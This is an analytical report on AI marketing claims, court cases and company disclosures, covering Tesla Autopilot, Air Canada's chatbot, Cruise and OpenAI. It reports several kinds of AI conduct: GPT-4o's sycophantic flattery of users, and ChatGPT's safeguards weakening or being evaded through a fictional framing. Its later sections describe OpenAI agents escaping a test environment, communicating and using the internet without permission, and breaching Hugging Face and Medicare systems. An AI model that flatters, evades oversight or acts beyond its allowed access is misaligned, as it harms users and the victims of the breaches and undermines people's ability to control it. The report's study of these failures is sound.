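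People who sue for damages usually have to prove more than the FTC does. In a Florida negligent misrepresentation case, for example, they must show that they themselves relied on the false statement and suffered harm as a result.

### Workado, DoNotPay and the SEC's first cases

The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, have both pursued small companies over claims about AI.

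| Company | What it claimed | What the authority alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not used the data that way | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024–25) | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the product matched a human lawyer | $193,000 |
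| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | A test on general text found 53% | None |

The Workado case is the clearest because the FTC could compare the advertised accuracy with a measured figure. On a sample with equal numbers of human and AI texts, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool was built to classify academic writing, although Workado told customers it had also been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The tool may therefore have worked reasonably well on academic papers, in which case the company had applied a narrow result to all writing. The FTC's order bars Workado from advertising an accuracy rate without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers.

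The FTC's case against DoNotPay rested on the company's lack of evidence for its claim. The agency alleged that DoNotPay had neither compared its chatbot's work with a lawyer's nor hired lawyers to check it. The FTC published no error rate, so the case doesn't show how bad DoNotPay's legal documents were. Customers who used the chatbot to dispute a parking ticket may have been satisfied.

The SEC found that Delphia had advertised a use of AI that did not exist, a practice known as "AI washing". No AI system failed, so any trust clients lost when they found out was due to a breach of integrity rather than competence.

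All four companies settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested the evidence. The authorities also had good reason to choose these cases, because a small company with a precise claim and no test results is easier to beat than a large one with a vague slogan and a big legal budget. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how common exaggeration is, or to which companies do it most. The three payments totaled $593,000, which would hardly deter a large technology company.

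### What regulators found about Tesla drivers

Before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the NTSB had investigated a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. It recommended that six carmakers stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, and find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. Tesla did not reply to the recommendations.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own investigation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recounts that the agency concluded Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". NHTSA found crashes across every version of Tesla's hardware in which the driver braked or steered late or not at all. It blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and the confidence the system encouraged by being easy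 to switch on and doing much of the driving. The agency also thought the name could lead people to overestimate the system, and noted that other carmakers generally preferred words such as "assist".

Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks, but still let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, and told Tesla of 20 crashes since the recall.

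These findings explain how drivers failed in the crashes NHTSA studied. They do not show that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because that would require comparing similar drivers on similar roads. They also do not separate the effect of the feature's name from the effect of its design. A driver who has watched a car steer itself flawlessly for a month might become complacent whatever the feature is called.

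### The Benavides verdict

On the evening of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving home on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a rural two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

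The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

Tesla also had a record of McGee's earlier behaviour. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock a driver out of Autopilot for ignoring its warnings. He often got round these lockouts by pulling over, putting the car into park and setting off again. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

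The plaintiffs made four claims against Tesla. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation because neither Benavides nor Angulo had heard or relied on Tesla's statements. Even if Tesla had misled McGee, that would not have been enough under Florida law. She also dismissed a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. The jury heard the other two claims, that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

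Tesla had given many warnings, but Judge Bloom ruled that a jury could still find them inadequate. On-screen messages told the driver to keep hold of the wheel but didn't explain that he might otherwise kill someone. The manual did explain this, but McGee had never read it, and an expert for the victims testified that it was hard to find on the touchscreen.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The sums follow from that split:

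- The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share was about $43 million.
- It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant as punishment and not as compensation.
- Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

The jury had to find more than a careless mistake to award punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, quotes the instruction on gross negligence, which required "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. That is close to the definition of an integrity breach, so this part of the verdict was worse for Tesla's reputation than readers might expect from its minority share of the fault.

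The jury in the Tesla Autopilot case never had to decide whether an exaggerated claim had caused the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies the main complaints about the design as Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and its weak checks on the driver's attention. The jury did hear about the name "Autopilot" and Musk's claims, which helped the victims argue that the danger was not obvious and that Tesla had been reckless. The victims' lawyer said the verdict concerned Tesla's "misrepresentations" about Autopilot as well as the technology itself, but this overstates the role of the marketing. The victims' expert on driver behaviour conceded that she had no study or data showing that the word "Autopilot" confused people.

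It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla under the rules in most states.

### Tesla's defence

Before the trial, Tesla said the crash "was caused by a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025). McGee's account largely supports that. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 miles per hour would have given him 11 seconds to react. About a minute before the crash, the car had also displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

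Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that its rivals did not routinely offer the features the victims wanted. It said Musk's remarks had prejudiced the jury because they were about future cars. It also warned that verdicts like this would discourage carmakers from adding safety features, since these might embolden a few reckless drivers.

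The argument that no other car would have braked in time may be true, but it answers only some of the criticism. Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways, and Judge Bloom cited evidence that the company had the technology to keep it off roads like Card Sound Road. Not all of Musk's remarks were about the distant future, either. In September 2016 he said that with improvements to its radar braking, the car would avoid hitting an object ahead, whether it was a pile of junk or "an alien spaceship", but McGee's car hit a parked Chevrolet.

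Tesla has a stronger argument about the cause. The victims' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The case against Tesla depends on the theory that McGee took his eyes off the road because he trusted the car. This theory is plausible and fits what psychologists know about automation bias and complacency, but nobody can test what he would have done that evening in a different car.

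Autopilot is not always to blame when a driver says it was on. In 2026 the NTSB found that a driver who crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Where the Tesla cases stand

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July, the attorneys general of all three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber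 of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed the same day with three other business groups, adds that some of the missing features had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for dangers that do not exist and be hit from behind. The appeals court has not yet published a decision.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reported in February that Tesla had since settled at least four other Autopilot cases, and more settlements followed. One of these later settlements concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had allowed the claim that Tesla fraudulently misrepresented Autopilot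 to go ahead, so a jury might have ruled directly on the marketing. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The report says the judge's ruling forced the settlement, but that ruling came 16 months earlier, and Tesla lost the Benavides trial in between.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Full Self-Driving is the more advanced system and can also handle city streets, but a driver must still supervise it. In December 2025 an administrative judge ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading and broke state law, and called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false". Tesla faced a 30-day sales suspension in the state. Electrek reported that Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026 only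 by agreeing to drop the "Autopilot" name, and that it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada.

California achieved this without having to prove that the names had caused any crashes. Not needing that proof is an advantage of regulating the claim itself, but it also means the state's victory is little evidence of harm. Tesla's decision to end Autopilot as a product is also weak evidence of lost trust, because the company was protecting its right to sell cars in its largest US market and may not have been responding to its customers at all.

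Customers who believe Tesla's advertising cheated them have had less success as a group. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that owners could not sue together over Full Self-Driving. They had no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court did not decide that the statement was true. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reported that the owners have asked a larger panel of the court's judges to reconsider.

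### IBM's Watson for Oncology

Some of the grandest claims about AI never came before a court or regulator. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon began promoting it as a tool for treating cancer that would read the medical literature and a patient's records, then suggest treatments with supporting evidence. In 2013, the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center announced that it was using Watson in a mission to eradicate cancer.

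University of Texas auditors reviewed that project in 2016. MD Anderson had spent $62 million on it, and doctors were still not using the system to treat patients. The auditors found that managers had bypassed the normal purchasing rules and had paid some bills without confirming that the work was done. The hospital had also moved to new medical records software that the Watson tool did not work with. The auditors stated that they were not judging Watson's scientific merits, although the audit is often cited as proof that Watson could not do the job. IBM maintained that the hospital could have put the tool into use if it had wanted to.

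Watson for Oncology was a separate product, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold to hospitals around the world. The evidence against it comes mainly from STAT, a medical news site, which reported in 2018 on internal IBM presentations from 2017 that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. Doctors had trained the system largely on a small number of invented patients, so it reflected their preferences more than the outcomes of real treatment. STAT found no evidence that any patient was harmed.

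Hospitals often tested Watson by measuring how frequently it agreed with their own doctors. Agreement was 93% in a study of breast cancer cases in India, but only about 33% at a Danish hospital, which dropped the product. Neither figure measures accuracy. A low score could mean that Watson was wrong, that the local doctors were wrong, or that Danish and American doctors treat the same cancer differently. A hospital with a high score gains little from the software, since its doctors already reach the same conclusions.

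IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to an investment firm. No one appears to have been injured, probably in part because doctors could recognise a bad recommendation and ignore it. McGee, by contrast, had handed over the task of noticing that something was wrong. An inflated claim does the most damage when the person who believes it has no other way to check the product in time.

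### Google's Bard advertisement

In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. The answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

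Bard's wrong answer may not have caused that loss, although many accounts attribute all of it to the error. Google also held an event in Paris that day to present its AI plans, which disappointed many observers, and Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before. Investors may have sold because they expected Google to lose customers to Microsoft, and might have done so even if Bard had answered the astronomy question correctly.

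Economists who study such events first subtract the price change they would expect given how the whole market moved. The main US share indexes all fell by less than 2% that day, which leaves most of Alphabet's drop unexplained. The method can therefore show that something about Alphabet worried investors, but it cannot identify which news did so when several pieces arrive within a day of each other. A share price also reflects investors' guesses about future profits, not the public's willingness to rely on a product. Alphabet's shares ended 2023 well above their level before the advertisement, but that does not show that the public had come to trust Bard.

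### Claims that later came true

AI has improved so quickly that some claims now describe real products, though they were false when companies made them. General-purpose chatbots can draft many of the routine legal letters that DoNotPay advertised, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. A company accused of exaggerating might reply that it had only made its claim too early.

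The law gives this reply little weight, because customers rely on the product they have, not on later versions. A better chatbot in 2026 doesn't help a person who sent a badly drafted legal letter in 2022. The reply is more reasonable for an honest forecast, such as Musk's prediction in 2017 that Tesla owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. An honest forecast can turn out wrong, but it misleads people when the company presents it in a way that makes them mistake it for a description of the car on sale.

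Even if a technology steadily improves, the product a customer already bought may never benefit. The Autopilot package McGee bought lacked the hardware that future self-driving software would need, so no software update could have made his car drive itself.

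## What companies disclosed about limits and failures, and when

Regulators can compare an advertisement with the product, but they have no claim to check when a company says nothing about a weakness. Much of the evidence of what staff knew, and when, comes from companies' own accounts of their failures and from the courts and regulators that later tested those accounts. In several cases, someone inside the company noticed the problem early, but colleagues missed its significance or decided to carry on.

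### Before and after a failure

Users need to know beforehand what a system cannot do so that they can decide how much to rely on it. After a failure, the people harmed, the authorities and the public need to know what happened so that they can seek compensation and prevent a repeat. A company can be good at disclosing limits and bad at disclosing failures, or the reverse.

The law treats warnings about a product's limits separately from reports of its failures. Negligence, product liability and consumer protection law all cover warnings to users. Duties to report a failure vary by industry. Since 2021, companies that run automated cars in the United States have had to report serious crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within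 15 days of discovering them, but most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Many other AI failures fall under no reporting rule.

A company usually looks worse for staying silent after a failure than before one. It may not know about a weakness until it causes harm, which suggests incompetence at most. Once the harm has happened, the company generally does know, and keeping quiet is a breach of integrity. The exception is a company that monitors its system so badly that it finds out late.

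### What only the company can see

A company can describe tests and internal objections that auditors and journalists rarely see. It can also count rare events across millions of private conversations, which no journalist or academic could do. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans.

For the same reason, nobody outside the company could check it. Reporting of such figures is also unreliable. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 500,000 users a week show signs of either psychosis or suicidal thoughts. That is less than half of the company's figure for suicidal thoughts alone.

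A company also chooses which events its account covers and when to publish it, often with lawsuits in mind. Statements that damage the company deserve more weight than those that excuse it, because a company has little reason to invent a mistake. Readers can also compare the account with findings by people the company doesn't control, such as a prosecutor with its documents, and with later disclosures, which sometimes reveal what an earlier one left out.

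### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel.

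Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the lower fare within a week. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the dispute to a small claims body in British Columbia.

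In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers sets out the airline's three defences. Air Canada said it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It said Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, which the chatbot's answer linked to. It also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers.

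Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, though the airline had not explained its argument. Commentators often attribute his description to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there.

To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

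- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The argument about the linked page concerned the fourth part. Rivers found that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not, and should not have to check one against the other. He rejected the contract defence because Air Canada had not supplied a copy of the terms. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The damages should have been C$20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced fare for the outward flight.)

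This case supports only limited conclusions about other companies, because small claims decisions do not bind other courts and Air Canada submitted so little evidence that a better-prepared airline might have done better. Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada knew of the error before Moffatt complained, so this was probably a failure of testing rather than an undisclosed limitation. The case is useful for Rivers's view that Air Canada had not done enough to inform Moffatt by publishing the right policy one click away from the wrong one. A clear notice beside the chatbot might have weakened Moffatt's case, although warnings do not always change how people use a system.

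### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and, a week after the release, published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account of how its checks had failed.

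OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's skills and behaviour "generally looked good", and ordinary users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests that decided whether a model could be released measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

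Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model by talking to it thought this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them identified the problem as sycophancy. The figures were favourable, however, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will score better, so the fault could look like an improvement. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as one of the reward signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

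OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release,
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a release even when the figures look good,
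- let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and
- announce even small updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

The last promise concerns disclosure. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, and its release notes gave few details. People who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice had no warning that its character would change. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

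The developer and writer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin" but praised the longer one, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after a service breaks down (Willison, 2025). The longer account deserves some trust, since OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it overrode its own testers. Still, the company published no test results and called its explanation of the training error an "early assessment". Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) sensibly compared OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its observed actions.

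OpenAI knew that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, but it apparently didn't know that this version was much worse. Whether it concealed a limitation depends on whether knowing about the general risk is enough. Inadequate testing explains the release better than concealment does.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had "validated, encouraged and assisted" their son's plans, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also claimed ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people close to him.

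The family could cite detailed figures in their complaint because they had Adam's chat history. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. According to Stokel-Walker, Adam's father told the US Senate that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the company never contacted his parents or the authorities. If that is accurate, OpenAI had software that detected the danger but no arrangement for a person to act on it.

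On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about ChatGPT's safeguards. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's statement that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks the company's rules.

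This is a clear admission of a limitation that matters most to people who talk to ChatGPT for months, and it came more than four months after Adam's death. OpenAI did not say when it discovered the problem, so it is unclear whether the company withheld a known danger. It did if staff had documented the weakness before April 2025. If they found it only while examining what had happened to Adam, the company had not tested long conversations well enough. The lawsuit may show when OpenAI knew, since the family's lawyers can demand internal documents.

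OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said he had evaded its safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. In a public statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said it would handle such cases "with care, transparency, and respect".

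The history of suicidal thoughts is relevant, but it doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a contributing cause, since bad advice may do the most harm to a person already at risk. The 100 referrals are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI had said in August that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT could have made many referrals to a helpline and still given dangerous answers later. A court would need to know when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote between them. The family's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it presumably includes each referral to a suicide hotline.

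OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide* reports that the company attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, because the terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The terms also told users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of factual information. This warned users that ChatGPT could get facts wrong, but the terms didn't disclose that its safeguards could weaken. Air Canada's linked page was a better disclosure because it at least contained the right information.

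No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was at fault. On 3 February 2026 a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others against the company for joint handling in San Francisco and suspended all of them until a trial judge took over. The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported the arrangement and Matthew Raine opposed it. OpenAI said in its *Update on mental health-related work* that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more cases. By October 2026 one legal group had taken part in 16 suits against the company in California courts, and it expected its four newest to join the combined proceeding.

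OpenAI was still working on the underlying weakness a year after Adam's death. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes changes that help the model detect signs of risk that build up gradually.

### Cruise

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. Cruise's statements to the authorities over the next few days damaged the company as much as the crash did.

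| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. |
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise met federal, state and city officials and played them a video of the crash. Its staff did not mention the dragging. |
| 13 October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) received the full video, after learning of the dragging from another agency. |
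| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stopped all driverless trips in the United States. |
| 19 November 2023 | Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. |
| 25 January 2024 | Cruise published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. |
| June 2024 | The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. |
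| 30 September 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. |
| 14 November 2024 | Cruise admitted to filing a false report in order to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stopped funding the taxi service. |

Cruise and the DMV disagreed about how much of the video Cruise showed at their meeting on 3 October. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, who interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, partly reconciled the two accounts. They concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging. When nobody asked about it, the staff did not bring it up.

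More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it by then, including senior managers and lawyers. The review found that the company's leaders had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. Those reports were wrong, since a human driver had hit the woman first, but Cruise left out the part for which its own software was to blame. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car had pulled over as if after a minor accident.

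Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise had hired the firm, which is a reason for caution, though the review was harsh enough to be useful. Ten months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with NHTSA. The admission does not strictly contradict the review, because the criminal case concerned that written report and not what staff had said in meetings. Still, Cruise's account of its own conduct became more damaging once prosecutors were involved.

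Cruise's concealment is the clearest integrity breach among these cases, but it does not explain everything that followed. The DMV said it suspended the permits both because Cruise had misrepresented safety information and because its cars were not safe enough for public roads. It might have acted on the second ground alone. When GM closed the service 14 months after the crash, it cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. Its rival Waymo was then carrying passengers in the same city. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits was a far heavier penalty than the three fines, which totaled about $2.1 million.

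### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced on 21 July, within two weeks of the attack, that its models were responsible. It published much more afterwards, including a technical report on 26 August.

The report included many embarrassing details. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, lists the signs the company had missed. In May, an internal team saw agents communicating with each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff traced it to the same unauthorised communication but decided that the test could continue. OpenAI also found evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded the kind of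 behaviour that led to the breach.

On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation. According to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, the team in charge did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. On-call staff elsewhere in the company had worked out part of this eight days earlier.

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signs could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is a weak excuse in the case of the 27 June alert, because staff noticed it, identified its source and made a decision about it. The record fits poor judgement under pressure better than indifference, although it doesn't show what those staff knew about the earlier sightings.

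METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own analysis on the same day as the report and concluded that more than 700 agents had taken part in the attack. METR presumably needed OpenAI's records, which limited its independence, but a check by an outsider with access is still better than none. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" to the company and to the world. Cris Thomas, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, objected to stories about an AI that "went rogue". He pointed out that people had designed the experiment and decided to keep it running after the warnings. His objection resembles Rivers's answer to Air Canada, that a company remains responsible for what its software does.

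The August report described one chain of events in detail, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for an account of the whole summer. Later disclosures showed how much it had left out. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

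The delay was longer than Cruise's, but it is harder to interpret. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within hours. Judging OpenAI's delay depends on when someone there first realised what the agent had done in the Medicare breach. If that was in June, OpenAI withheld serious news from a government for about three months. If the company discovered the breach only in September, while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, it told the government promptly, but its failure to notice an intrusion by its own software all summer was still a worrying competence breach.

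The contrast with Hugging Face is also awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI announced that breach within two weeks, but the victim was another company that would have had every reason to disclose it. OpenAI seems to have faced no comparable pressure in the Medicare case, since the Australian authorities apparently had not noticed the intrusion. Failures that nobody else has discovered can be a better test of a company's honesty.

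### The price of candour

Companies that publish their mistakes give evidence to people who want to sue them. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. To support this accusation, they cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face breach. Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Alabama had sent the company a subpoena two days before the technical report came out.

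A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less next time, because the rule that keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages does not cover a company's blog posts. Giving AI companies the same protection would probably make their accounts more complete, but it would also make it harder for families such as the Raines to use a company's admissions against it. That is a serious drawback when those admissions may be the only evidence of what the company knew.

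Cruise, by contrast, was probably harmed more by its silence than it would have been by the truth. But Cruise was caught because a video existed and another agency had seen it. A company whose failure leaves no trace outside its own computers risks much less by staying silent, so voluntary disclosure is least dependable for the failures that are hardest for outsiders to discover.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

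The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, gives a broader view of AI developers' openness than individual cases can. It scores major developers out of 100 for how much they publish about their main foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that other products can be built on. Developers get one point for each item of information they publish, such as where the training data came from or what they do to reduce risks.

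*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, gives 13 companies an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their models' data, the models' risks or how they reduce those risks. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading labs, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

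The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline in transparency. The researchers revised their list of items between the two editions and scored several companies for the first time. New entrants with very low scores pull the average down even if no existing company became more secretive, but they don't explain the whole fall. Without xAI and Midjourney, the other 11 companies would still average only about 45.

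How much a company discloses seems to depend partly on who its customers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more open than the rest, especially about how they build their models, where they score around five times as many points. A business can ask questions before it signs a contract for a model, but members of the public who use a free chatbot lack that bargaining power and are also less able to protect themselves.

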